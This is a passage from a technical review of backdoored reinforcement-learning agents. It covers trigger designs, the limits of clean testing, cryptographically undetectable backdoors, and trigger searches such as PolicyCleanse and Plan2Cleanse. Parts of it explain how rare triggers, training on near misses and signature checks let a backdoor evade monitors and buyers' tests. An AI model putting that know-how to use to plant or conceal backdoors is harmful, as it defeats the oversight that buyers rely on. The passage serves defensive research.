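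In both LavaWorld versions, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal square, and the backdoor makes it walk into lava. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a ball or a key, goes down a corridor and has to pick the matching object. The backdoor makes it pick the other one. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one, and the trigger makes it do the reverse. Ashcraft and colleagues mostly used the same eight-to-two mix of clean and triggered copies as the 2021 study of in-distribution triggers, and they changed the reward in the triggered copies.

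| Environment | Trigger | Success without trigger | Attacker's success with trigger | Training runs in which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All observed values multiplied or increased by a fixed number | 98–99% | 98% | 242 of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Five lava squares in a cross | 100% | 93% | 99 of 741 |
| Colorful Memory | A pattern of wall colours | 100% | 100% | 242 of 360 |
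| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two moving blocks at fixed angles to the robot | 98% | 98% | 239 of 240 |

The success rates in the first three rows come from agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected because they had learned well. The last column covers a wider set of training runs and counts those with at least 95% success when the trigger was present. The lava cross was clearly hard to teach, but the 642 failures should give a buyer little reassurance, because an attacker can keep training agents until one works.

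Ashcraft and colleagues recognise that a natural trigger is a risk for the attacker, because it may appear in the buyer's tests and expose the backdoor. The attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a rare trigger. In Colorful Memory, for example, each wall square has one of six colours, chosen at random in every episode. A trigger made of three squares has $6^3 = 216$ possible patterns, so it would appear by chance about 93 times in 20,000 clean episodes, the number of episodes Guo and Huang collected for PolicyGuard. A trigger made of nine squares has $6^9$, or about 10 million, possible patterns, so the chance of seeing it even once in 20,000 episodes is about one in 500.

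If the three-square trigger appears 93 times and the agent picks the wrong object each time, its success rate is still about 99.5%. A buyer who saved only the average would probably accept the agent, but with the starting states saved too, they could look through the failures and find the same three colours in all of them.

A monitor may have more trouble, because it learns from the same data. PolicyGuard scores a step by how uncertain a statistical model of the clean runs is about it. For a step that exactly repeats $n$ steps in the clean data, Guo and Huang's bound on this uncertainty simplifies to

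$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise that the model allows for. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. With no earlier example the bound is 1, with one example it is 0.09, and with 93 it is 0.001. The model has then learned the triggered behaviour as normal. Real steps rarely repeat exactly, and PolicyGuard condenses its clean data into at most a few hundred representative points, so a rare trigger might still stand out. But collecting more data of the same kind could make it less noticeable. Filters that learn a "safe" set of observations from clean runs have a similar weakness.

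If the buyer controls the starting states and suspects that the colours in the first room matter, it can test all 216 patterns with both objects and both arrangements at the end of the corridor, which takes only 864 episodes. Testing every pattern is impossible for the nine-square trigger, but patterns similar to the trigger may also reveal the backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their backdoored agents often misbehaved when the wall colours only resembled the trigger. They reduced this problem by adding near misses to the training and rewarding the correct behaviour. If an attacker skips that step, many more patterns can expose the backdoor in clean tests.

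It is harder to say what counts as natural when objects move. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, two blocks can easily drift into the trigger position for a moment, but they are very unlikely to follow the robot in formation. Ashcraft and colleagues leave open whether the whole sequence counts as in-distribution. Their agents see only one moment at a time, so a brief coincidence is enough to present the trigger.

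### When the test differs from deployment

Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that it can undermine a test's verdict. Guo and Huang acknowledge that a clean environment may not be feasible when deployment differs significantly from the test, and that nobody has validated PolicyGuard's uncertainty score under real-world conditions such as noisy sensors. In their simulated tests, detection became much worse once they added random noise with a magnitude above 0.2.

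False alarms are likely, since the score measures unfamiliarity and a harmless new situation is also unfamiliar. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and the buyer sets the alarm to go off on 1% of clean simulated steps. That is six alarms a minute. If noise from the real camera pushes 5% of ordinary steps over the limit, there will be 30 a minute, and someone will soon turn the monitor off or raise the limit until it misses attacks.

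Recent measurements suggest that success rates in simulation and reality often differ widely. When Hickok ran five control systems on both a real arm and its digital twin, all five had higher success rates on the twin, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly lower than real success, by 7 to 14 points. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports still larger differences, including one policy that stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones.

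These are mostly policies trained on human demonstrations, but reinforcement learning has no obvious protection against the same problem. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulation on two systems with real-world components. It scored below 0.03 on a scale where random play conventionally counts as 0 and a human player as 1.

In the robot-arm studies, all three simulators largely preserved the ranking of the policies, and Hickok's five policies ranked exactly the same on the real arm as in simulation. But a ranking is of limited use to a buyer with one agent to accept or reject, and a simulator that ranks policies correctly in one setup may not do so in another. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real runs in which SIMPLER, an earlier simulator that had done well in its original tests, agreed only weakly with the real ranking.

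The gap between the simulator and the real world can hide a backdoor as well as imitate one. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their real depth camera return zeros for parts of the image. An attacker could train an agent to respond to such a patch of zeros. If the buyer's simulator models a perfect camera, the trigger will never appear, however many episodes the buyer runs.

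### Checks that support the assumption

A buyer can repeat its tests in a second simulator from a different developer, preferably one that the supplier didn't use for training. If both simulators start from the same state and receive the same command, their results should differ when one of them discards the action. They will also differ for innocent reasons. *SimFoundry* compares its own simulator with PolaRiS, where most policies did poorly even when they succeeded in reality. That comparison tested realism, not tampering, but it suggests that a buyer who finds a disagreement between two simulators should check the logs before accusing anyone.

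A few dozen matched runs on real hardware can help settle such disagreements. Hickok and *DREAM* both used this check, which gives the buyer its own estimate of the gap. The runs can also be used to set a monitor's alarm level with real sensor noise. The number of simulated runs matters too. In the soft-body study mentioned above, the correlation with real success rates was stable when more simulated episodes were run, and this correlation never fell below 0.897.

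Provenance records list who wrote the simulator, the training library and any built-in opponents, which versions the supplier used, and who has changed them since. The buyer could use these records to check whether its "independent" simulator is a modified copy of the supplier's, but not whether the original developer was honest. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators so that someone can inspect the code, but they call inspection fallible and don't test how often it would find Daze.

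There is more direct evidence for comparing the agent with a trusted one, though the results depend on what the buyer compares. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, ordinary agents reached the green circle in 99% of clean episodes and backdoored agents in 98%, so comparing clean scores would reveal almost nothing. With the trigger present, ordinary agents drove to the red circle 3% to 4% of the time and backdoored agents 98% of the time. Ashcraft and colleagues made this second comparison knowing the trigger, which a buyer doesn't know.

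A trusted agent can help the buyer interpret alarms. The buyer fits one monitor to the trusted agent and another to the supplier's agent. If both monitors react to a new floor or camera, the environment is probably the cause. If only the supplier's agent starts behaving oddly, the buyer has a specific scene to investigate. The trusted agent must be trained with a different simulator and training library, or both agents may have the same backdoor.

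## What good behaviour in clean tests can rule out

Suppose the buyer has built an environment it trusts and run the agent there for 20,000 episodes without a failure. This is good evidence that the agent rarely fails under the tested conditions, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears.

### What 20,000 clean episodes show

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails in one episode, according to the buyer's failure rule. If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The buyer can then work out how large $p$ would have to be for a spotless record to have only a 5% chance:

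$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ episodes without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 20,000 episodes, this upper limit is 0.015%, or one failure in about 6,700 episodes.

Repeating an identical episode adds no evidence. If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic and the buyer runs 200 starting positions 100 times each, the buyer has only 200 different episodes, and the bound rises to 1.5%. The bound also applies only to the overall failure rate across the test's mixture of scenes. If forklifts appear in 2% of the 20,000 episodes, the buyer has seen 400 episodes with forklifts and can only bound the failure rate in those at 0.75%.

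Confirming a very low failure rate takes a huge amount of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million safe miles. By the $3/n$ rule, the manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

### Finding ordinary rare failures more cheaply

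Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a faster way to find failures than random testing, using two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid had to stay on its feet from a random starting pose. A typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

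Their method uses failures from early in training, when the agent fails much more often. They recorded which starting conditions made these weaker versions fail, and trained a network to predict the risk of failure from the starting condition. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Over five agents, the median reduction in episodes needed was a factor of 198 in the driving task and 3,100 in the humanoid task, where the search typically took 33 episodes.

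Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because a test full of difficult cases makes the agent look worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p_X(x_t)$ is how likely its starting condition is in normal use, and $q(x_t)$ is how likely it is in the test. If the test picks a condition 100 times as often as it occurs in normal use, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence.

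Researchers have since applied importance sampling to other problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it to certify failure probabilities for whole sets of starting states, and cites a 2025 method for black-box autonomous systems that adapts its sampling to the system's current state. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It also describes under-coverage, in which the altered sampling rarely reaches some of the more likely failures, so a few runs get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

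These methods offer the buyer of a sealed agent little help against a backdoor. The 2018 method needs data from earlier versions of the agent, which the supplier holds and could falsify. It also assumes that those versions fail in similar ways to the finished one, an assumption that fails if someone adds the backdoor by editing the finished weights. Even a perfect estimate would give only the agent's failure rate in normal use, where the trigger may never appear.

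### When an attacker chooses the moment

Suppose two agents never fail in the clean environment, but one is sound and the other fails whenever it sees the trigger. Their test records look the same, however many episodes the buyer runs, so the buyer must estimate the same failure rate for both. If the attacker presents the trigger in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes after deployment, the sound agent's failure rate is 0 and the other's is $\delta$. The buyer's estimate is therefore wrong by at least $\delta/2$ for one of them. If the attacker presents the trigger in every episode, the backdoored agent always fails, and the figure of 0.015% is irrelevant.

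Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, proves a version of this for tests in which the trigger sometimes appears by chance. Suppose it appears with probability $\varepsilon$ in each of $m$ tests and raises the expected loss by $L$. Then for at least one of the two agents, any estimate of the risk in deployment has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

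More testing reduces only the last factor. After 20,000 episodes in the Colorful Memory environment, it is still 0.998 for the nine-square colour pattern but almost zero for the three-square one. So 20,000 episodes without a failure are good evidence against a trigger that occurs naturally in more than 0.015% of episodes and reliably causes a visible failure, but almost no evidence about rarer triggers.

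### Trying triggers blindly

The buyer could insert possible triggers itself instead of waiting for one to appear. The trigger patch used in TrojDRL is 3 × 3 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, $256^9$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, different patches of that size are possible at a single location on the screen. At a million patches a second, trying them all would take about 150 million years.

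A trigger that is a short sequence of moves is easier to find. If an opponent has six possible actions and the trigger is an exact sequence of ten, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible sequences. By the same calculation as for clean episodes, the buyer needs about 181 million random tries for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger. Trying each sequence once takes at most 60 million tries. A simulator that runs a thousand sequences a second would finish the 181 million random tries in about 50 hours, but a physical robot that needs one second for each would take nearly six years. With 20 steps instead of ten, there are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences, which is too many even for the simulator.

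These figures also hold only if one try is enough to recognise the trigger. In the ant race that Wang and colleagues used, the backdoored agent sometimes won even when the trigger was present, so the buyer would have to play many games with each candidate sequence.

Choosing tests more cleverly doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava considers triggers scattered at random among all possible inputs, so a miss doesn't help the tester decide where to look next. In that case, if a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs are triggers, $m$ tests have at most an $m\varepsilon$ chance of hitting one, even if the tester uses earlier answers to choose later tests.

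### Why learned backdoors are often easier to find

Backdoors that a network learns in training are usually less exact than this. TrojDRL's attacker, for example, doesn't reward the agent for playing normally when it sees a patch slightly darker than the trigger. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so the darker patch may also trigger the backdoor, as similar wall colours often did in Colorful Memory.

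The search can be much shorter if the backdoor also responds to near-copies of its trigger. Suppose it responds whenever each of the nine pixels is within 32 shades of the right value. For pixels that aren't close to black or white, 65 of the 256 shades then work, and about one random patch in 228,000 triggers the backdoor. In the ten-step example, if any seven correct moves are enough, 16,176 of the 60 million sequences work, and the buyer needs about 11,200 random tries instead of 181 million. I chose these tolerances for illustration, and real ones will vary from agent to agent.

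A trigger that is too unreliable for an attacker can still be easy for a tester to find. TrojDRL's fixed pattern worked on the TurtleBot3 only about a third of the time, but a buyer who happened to try it would probably notice within a few runs. If partial matches make the agent play slightly worse, those small drops in performance can guide a search towards the trigger, as in the work of Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

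An attacker can remove these clues by training the agent on near misses, as Ashcraft and colleagues did, or by hard-coding the exact trigger.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

An attacker can go further by using cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

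The construction uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to mark their updates as genuine. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but without the secret key they can't feasibly forge one, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

The attacker divides each input into a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a block $\sigma$ of $n$ bits, which is long enough to hold a signature. If $h$ is the original classifier, with outputs between −1 and 1, the backdoored one is

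$$
\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

In an ordinary input, $\sigma$ is just data, so the signature check fails and the original classifier decides. To force a decision, the attacker sets $y$ to that decision, signs $(w, y)$ with the secret key and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, and the input must be longer than $n+1$ bits.

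The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

"Undetectable with query access" has an exact meaning here. Let $A$ be any test that can try whatever inputs it likes on the classifier, choose each one in the light of earlier answers, and end with a verdict of 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The only restriction is that its running time must not grow faster than some fixed power of $n$. Then

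$$\left|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The left side is the difference between how often the test flags the clean classifier as backdoored and how often it flags the backdoored one. The right side shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$, so for large $n$ the test is barely better than guessing. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so telling them apart would require forging one.

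The theorem shows that such backdoors exist. It doesn't show that a typical backdoor is one of them, and it doesn't cover a tester with unlimited time. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the network may recognise the signature check, but even that person couldn't construct an input that triggers it. A buyer that recorded a real attack could replay the recorded input but couldn't use it to make a new one.

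The same paper describes backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues adapted one of these backdoors to two modern kinds of image network. They conjecture, but don't prove, that it is undetectable there. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature version to an image classifier by hiding the message and signature in the picture.

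### From classifiers to agents

A classifier takes one input and gives one answer, while an agent acts many times and influences what it sees next. Applying the theorem to agents is therefore an inference, but the proof seems to apply to them too. Suppose the supplier delivers a program that checks every observation for a valid signature, following $\pi_{\text{win}}$ until it finds one and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ from then on. Until it finds one, it acts exactly like the sound agent, so the environment responds in the same way. If an efficient test could tell the two apart, a forger could run that test on the sound agent in a simulator, check each observation with the public key and pick out a valid signature. The argument holds for any reasonable number of steps, whether or not the agent has memory or chooses its actions at random.

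*LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for agents, argues that constructions for classifiers can't be reused directly because agents reason in several steps and call tools. This is a difficulty for a watermark that has to work through an agent's plans. But a backdoor in a sealed program only requires the signature to reach the agent intact.

Even getting a signature to the agent can be hard. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and a 3 × 3 grey patch holds only 72 bits. An opponent with six possible moves conveys about 2.6 bits per step, so it would need 199 steps to send a signature, which the ten-step limit in the mobile operator's threat model would rule out. A larger printed patch could hold enough bits, but the camera would have to read them correctly despite glare and changes in distance. The malicious phone in the operator's network can send a signature much more easily,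 because it can report any measurements. If each report holds at least 52 bits, ten reports are enough.

These limits offer little comfort to a buyer who can't read the program, because the attacker then doesn't need a signature and can just have the program compare its input with a secret random pattern. If the secret is a 72-bit patch, $m$ tests find it with probability at most $m/2^{72}$, so a million tests a second for a year would have about one chance in 150 million of finding it. Cryptography also protects the backdoor against people who read the program or see the trigger in use. But the blind search of 60 million sequences still works against a backdoor with an exact ten-step trigger.

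The attacker has a weaker theoretical guarantee when the backdoor is planted in an ordinary network. Under certain assumptions, Vyas and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much their weight edit can change an agent's return when no trigger is present. This limits what a buyer can learn by comparing average scores, but a well-chosen input might still expose the edit.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

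A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks the program to add the two answers, 27 and 23, which gives 50. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error very small, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

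With only query access to a machine-learning model, the defender can query it on random inputs related to the input of interest and compute the answer from the replies. Each random input, taken alone, looks like an ordinary one, so a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will probably answer it correctly, even if the attacker has corrupted the model's answer to the original input.

The method depends on a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These are assumptions about the task, so an attacker can't break them by tampering with the model. The model must also have good average accuracy, and the procedure must take fewer resources than training a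 new model, since otherwise there would be no reason to buy one. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

A simpler remedy is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that this can cancel a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes, and the noise needed to cancel those may ruin the model's normal performance. The later paper rejects this kind of averaging because an attacker can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs.

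Most reinforcement-learning tasks don't obviously meet the conditions of the 2024 results. The best move in Breakout is unlikely to be a simple polynomial of the pixel values, and many situations have more than one good action. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the average of the two steering commands may take it into the obstacle. The method looks more promising for a controller whose correct output is nearly a linear function of a few measurements, such as one that keeps a tank at a set temperature. The buyer would also need to be able to change the controller's inputs and replace its outputs while it runs.

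## Searching for hidden triggers before deployment

A defender who can't neutralise a backdoor without knowing its trigger can try to find the trigger. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both do this for agents whose internals the defender can't inspect. In both, the defender takes the attacker's role and searches for inputs that make the agent fail, using the agent's losses as the reward for the search.

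In a two-player contest, let $R(s_t, a_t, b_t)$ be the agent's reward at step $t$ when the agent takes action $a_t$ and its opponent makes move $b_t$. The defender controls the opponent and receives the negated reward, $r_t^- = -R(s_t, a_t, b_t)$. It looks for the sequence of moves with the highest expected total:

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r_t^-\right].$$

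The agent's policy stays fixed during the search, so the defender can treat it as part of the environment. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but both searches rely on near-copies of the trigger making the agent play slightly worse. A trigger that works only when matched exactly doesn't provide this clue.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to make the agent lose

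Guo and colleagues first measured how quickly a triggered agent's failure becomes detectable. They ran the failing policy and the normal one against an opponent that moved at random, and compared their cumulative rewards. The rewards were hard to tell apart in the first few steps but clearly different after about 40. Anyone testing for triggers therefore has to keep observing the agent after the suspicious moves end.

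PolicyCleanse trains an opponent network, the probe, to play against the agent. In the "performing" phase, the probe moves freely for 40 steps in the ant race or 10 steps in the humanoid contests, and its reward at each step is the negative of the agent's. In the "observing" phase, the probe stands still for 50 more steps while the program adds up the agent's rewards. The probe gains 1,000 points if the agent does badly enough and loses 1,000 otherwise. A humanoid agent does badly enough if it falls. For ants, PolicyCleanse uses an outlier test, which also appears in Plan2Cleanse. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the probe, and the two phases repeat.

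The pause in the middle makes the test stricter. A skilled opponent can beat an agent by fighting it, but this probe has to cause a failure that continues after the probe stops moving.

Whether a trigger works can depend on where the players start. Guo and colleagues therefore fix the starting conditions with a random seed, train one probe for that seed, and repeat this with many other seeds. They flag the agent if any probe finds a trigger.

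The experiments covered 50 backdoored and 50 ordinary agents of each type in each contest. When triggered, some backdoored agents failed as fast as possible, while others moved at random or stood still. Within 2,000 rounds of training, the probes found a trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. The probes never found a trigger in an ordinary agent, so with 500 seeds the method classified every agent correctly.

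In a separate test on three of the contests, searching with one seed identified about 80% of the backdoored agents, and searching with three seeds identified all of them. That test presumably used backdoors that were easier to find, since three independent seeds with an 11.6% detection rate each would catch only about 31%. If the method finds a trigger, it usually does so within a thousand rounds, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

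PolicyCleanse can also repair the agent if the buyer has its weights. For each bad step in the recorded failures, the defender searches for the action that would have led to the highest return and puts it into the recording. The defender then trains the agent to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal episodes. The repaired agents' win rate was at least 3% higher than that of agents repaired by ordinary further training. In the ant race, however, the repair got worse when Guo and colleagues used more than 1,000 triggers.

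### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of moves

Training a probe takes many games, and the probe can settle on moves that harm the agent only slightly. Chen and colleagues instead search the moves directly with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries moves in a simulator, mostly exploring the sequences that have looked best so far.

Each point in the tree is a situation in the game, and each branch is a move the opponent could make there. The search follows the tree to a point it hasn't fully explored, picks a new move for the opponent, and lets the agent respond. The simulator returns the next situation and the agent's reward, which the program negates. The program then plays on to a fixed depth, 60 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids, to measure how much worse the agent does.

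In a board game, a program can list the legal moves. Here the opponent sets eight numbers per step if it is an ant and 17 if it is a humanoid, so a complete sequence consists of 480 or 170 numbers, each of which can take any value in a range. To choose among so many moves, Plan2Cleanse divides them into Voronoi cells. The cell of a move that the search has already tried contains every move that is closer to it than to any other tried move:

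$$\mathcal{V}(b^{(i)}) = \{\, b : \lVert b - b^{(i)} \rVert \le \lVert b - b^{(j)} \rVert \text{ for all } j \ne i \,\}.$$

Suppose the opponent controls one joint with a setting between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Each setting belongs to the cell of the nearest tried one, so the cells run from 0 to 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.7, and from 0.7 to 1. With a certain probability, the search picks the next setting from the whole range. Otherwise it picks one from the cell of the setting that has harmed the agent most. If that is 0.5, the next setting lies between 0.35 and 0.7, and trying it splits this cell into smaller ones. The search therefore samples the harmful region more and more finely but continues to sample elsewhere.

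After each simulated line of play, the program updates the value of the moves that led there:

$$\hat Q(s_t, b_t) \leftarrow r_t^- + \gamma \max_{b_{t+1}} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}).$$

Plan2Cleanse uses a max-backup, which scores each move by the most harmful continuation found after it. Tree searches often use the average instead, but then the search could abandon the branch that leads to the trigger. If one continuation in ten makes the agent lose 50 points and the other nine make it lose none, the average loss is only 5. A maximum also keeps failures that happened by chance, such as a humanoid stumbling, so Plan2Cleanse replays the highest-scoring sequences and accepts only those that reliably cause a failure.

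### Deciding whether a bad result is a trigger

For ants, "failure" means an unusually low return. The defender first plays 500 random sequences against the agent and records the negated return of each one as its score. It takes the median of these scores and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between a score and that median. A candidate counts as a trigger if

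$$\text{score} \ge \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. (Chen and colleagues print the rule in a form that compares a standardised index with a threshold in reward units. The version here follows Guo and colleagues, whose formula is consistent.)

In an invented example with seven random sequences instead of 500, the agent's returns are 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4. The scores are the negatives of these numbers, and their median is −8. The distances from the median are 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the MAD is 2. The threshold is −8 + 4 × 1.4826 × 2, or about 3.9. A sequence that gives the agent a return of −6 has a score of 6 and counts as a trigger. A sequence that gives it a return of −1 has a score of 1 and doesn't count, although the agent did worse than with any of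 the random sequences.

Medians are useful here because a random sequence may hit the trigger by chance. If the worst of the seven returns had been −40 instead of 4, the median and the MAD would not have changed. With the mean and standard deviation, the threshold would have risen to about 70, and the test would have missed a real trigger with a score of 40.

The rule still needs the replay because a harmless sequence can pass it by chance. Under a normal distribution, this would happen about once in 32,000 tries. A search that tries 1,000 sequences would have a 3% chance of at least one false hit, and 500 such searches would produce about 16 false hits.

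The reference games could also hide a backdoor. Guo and colleagues compare the probe's result with 500 games against an opponent that stands still, but standing still was the trigger in the original opponent-action attack by Wang and colleagues. An agent with that trigger might do badly in all 500 games, so another bad result would not stand out. A buyer can guard against this by first checking that the agent's returns in the reference games are reasonable.

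For humanoids and mobile networks, Chen and colleagues use the failure rules described earlier (a fall and a lost connection, respectively) instead of the outlier rule.

### How often the searches succeed

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each MuJoCo contest and for the simulated mobile network. They mixed 2,000 normal episodes with 500 triggered ones. The triggers included deliberate movements, such as bending a particular limb, and random sequences of moves. They ran each search method with 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds on which a method found at least one valid trigger, and it groups the network backdoors by how often the trigger takes effect.

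| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Network, highly responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, least responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse does better than PolicyCleanse except on the most responsive network backdoors, where the two are practically equal. Its advantage is largest where the trigger rarely takes effect. Part of the difference comes from the episode limit, since PolicyCleanse reached about 80% on humanoids in its original paper with 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000. Plan2Cleanse also found triggers in fewer simulation steps, averaging 46 against 765 for humanoids and 384 against 1,296 for ants.

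On ants, random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse. If every random try had the same chance of success, a success rate of 0.586 over 1,000 tries would mean that about one sequence in 1,100 worked. Random search would not find one exact sequence of 480 numbers that often, so these backdoors must respond to a wide range of movements. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's limited range of motion makes accidental triggers more likely. A buyer should always run random search alongside a more sophisticated method, because it shows how much of that method's success comes from triggers being easy to find.

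The triggers that Plan2Cleanse found were similar but not identical to the real ones. For humanoids, the found triggers were an average distance of 2.5 from the real trigger, compared with 3.7 for ordinary moves. For ants, the averages were 1.9 and 2.4. This suggests that the search located the planted behaviour, though the evidence is weaker for ants.

The method found no triggers in ordinary agents. It also produced no false alarms in 100,000 episodes with random noise added to the rewards. Detection stayed close to 1 when the agent received a reward only at the end of the game.

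Chen and colleagues use a different procedure for triggers that are image patches in Atari games. They divide the screen into 49 squares, paint over one square at a time, and check whether the agent changes its action. If this happens for exactly one square, that square gets a vote. Across four trigger patterns, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the square with the trigger. When they showed a trigger to an ordinary agent, only 18 of 1,000 frames produced a vote.

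However, the trigger was already on the screen in about a tenth of those frames. The procedure locates a patch that an attacker is displaying, so it would find nothing in a clean environment. A buyer who wants to find observation triggers before deployment would have to supply the candidate patches, and would then face the same enormous number of possibilities as in the blind search.

### Replacing the agent's actions at run time

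Plan2Cleanse can also use its findings after deployment, without changing the agent's weights. The search produces a tree of dangerous situations and, for each one, the Voronoi cells of the moves that led to a failure. While the agent runs, the program checks whether the opponent's latest move falls into one of these cells. If it doesn't, the agent acts as usual.

If it does, the program simulates the next few steps several hundred times. The first simulation uses the agent's own choices, and the others add a little random noise to those choices for the first few steps, then leave them unchanged. The program then carries out the first action from the simulation with the highest return. Looking four steps ahead was enough for humanoids, and looking further added little.

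With triggers present, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its races without a defence, 39.7% after the PolicyCleanse repair and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. An ordinary agent with no backdoor won 47.0%. Since the agent using Plan2Cleanse did better than the ordinary one, the method's lookahead probably improves play in itself, and some of the gain may not come from removing the backdoor. Giving an ordinary agent the same lookahead would help separate the two effects.

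The result was weaker for ants, where Plan2Cleanse brought the win rate to 31.3% and PolicyCleanse to 40.3%. Chen and colleagues say this is because triggers affect ants more subtly, with the bad behaviour spread over more of the episode. In this case, a buyer with access to the weights would be better off with the repair. In the mobile network, Plan2Cleanse restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second for the two less responsive groups of backdoors, compared with 12.1 under an ordinary controller.

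This defence takes longer the more steps it has to simulate. For the mobile network, it simulates about 50 steps in 26 milliseconds. If each step took equally long in the humanoid contest, the 2,000 steps needed there would take about a second, and a humanoid may already have fallen over by then. The defence also reacts only to triggers that the search has found, so it does nothing if the search finds none.

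### When the search misses a backdoor

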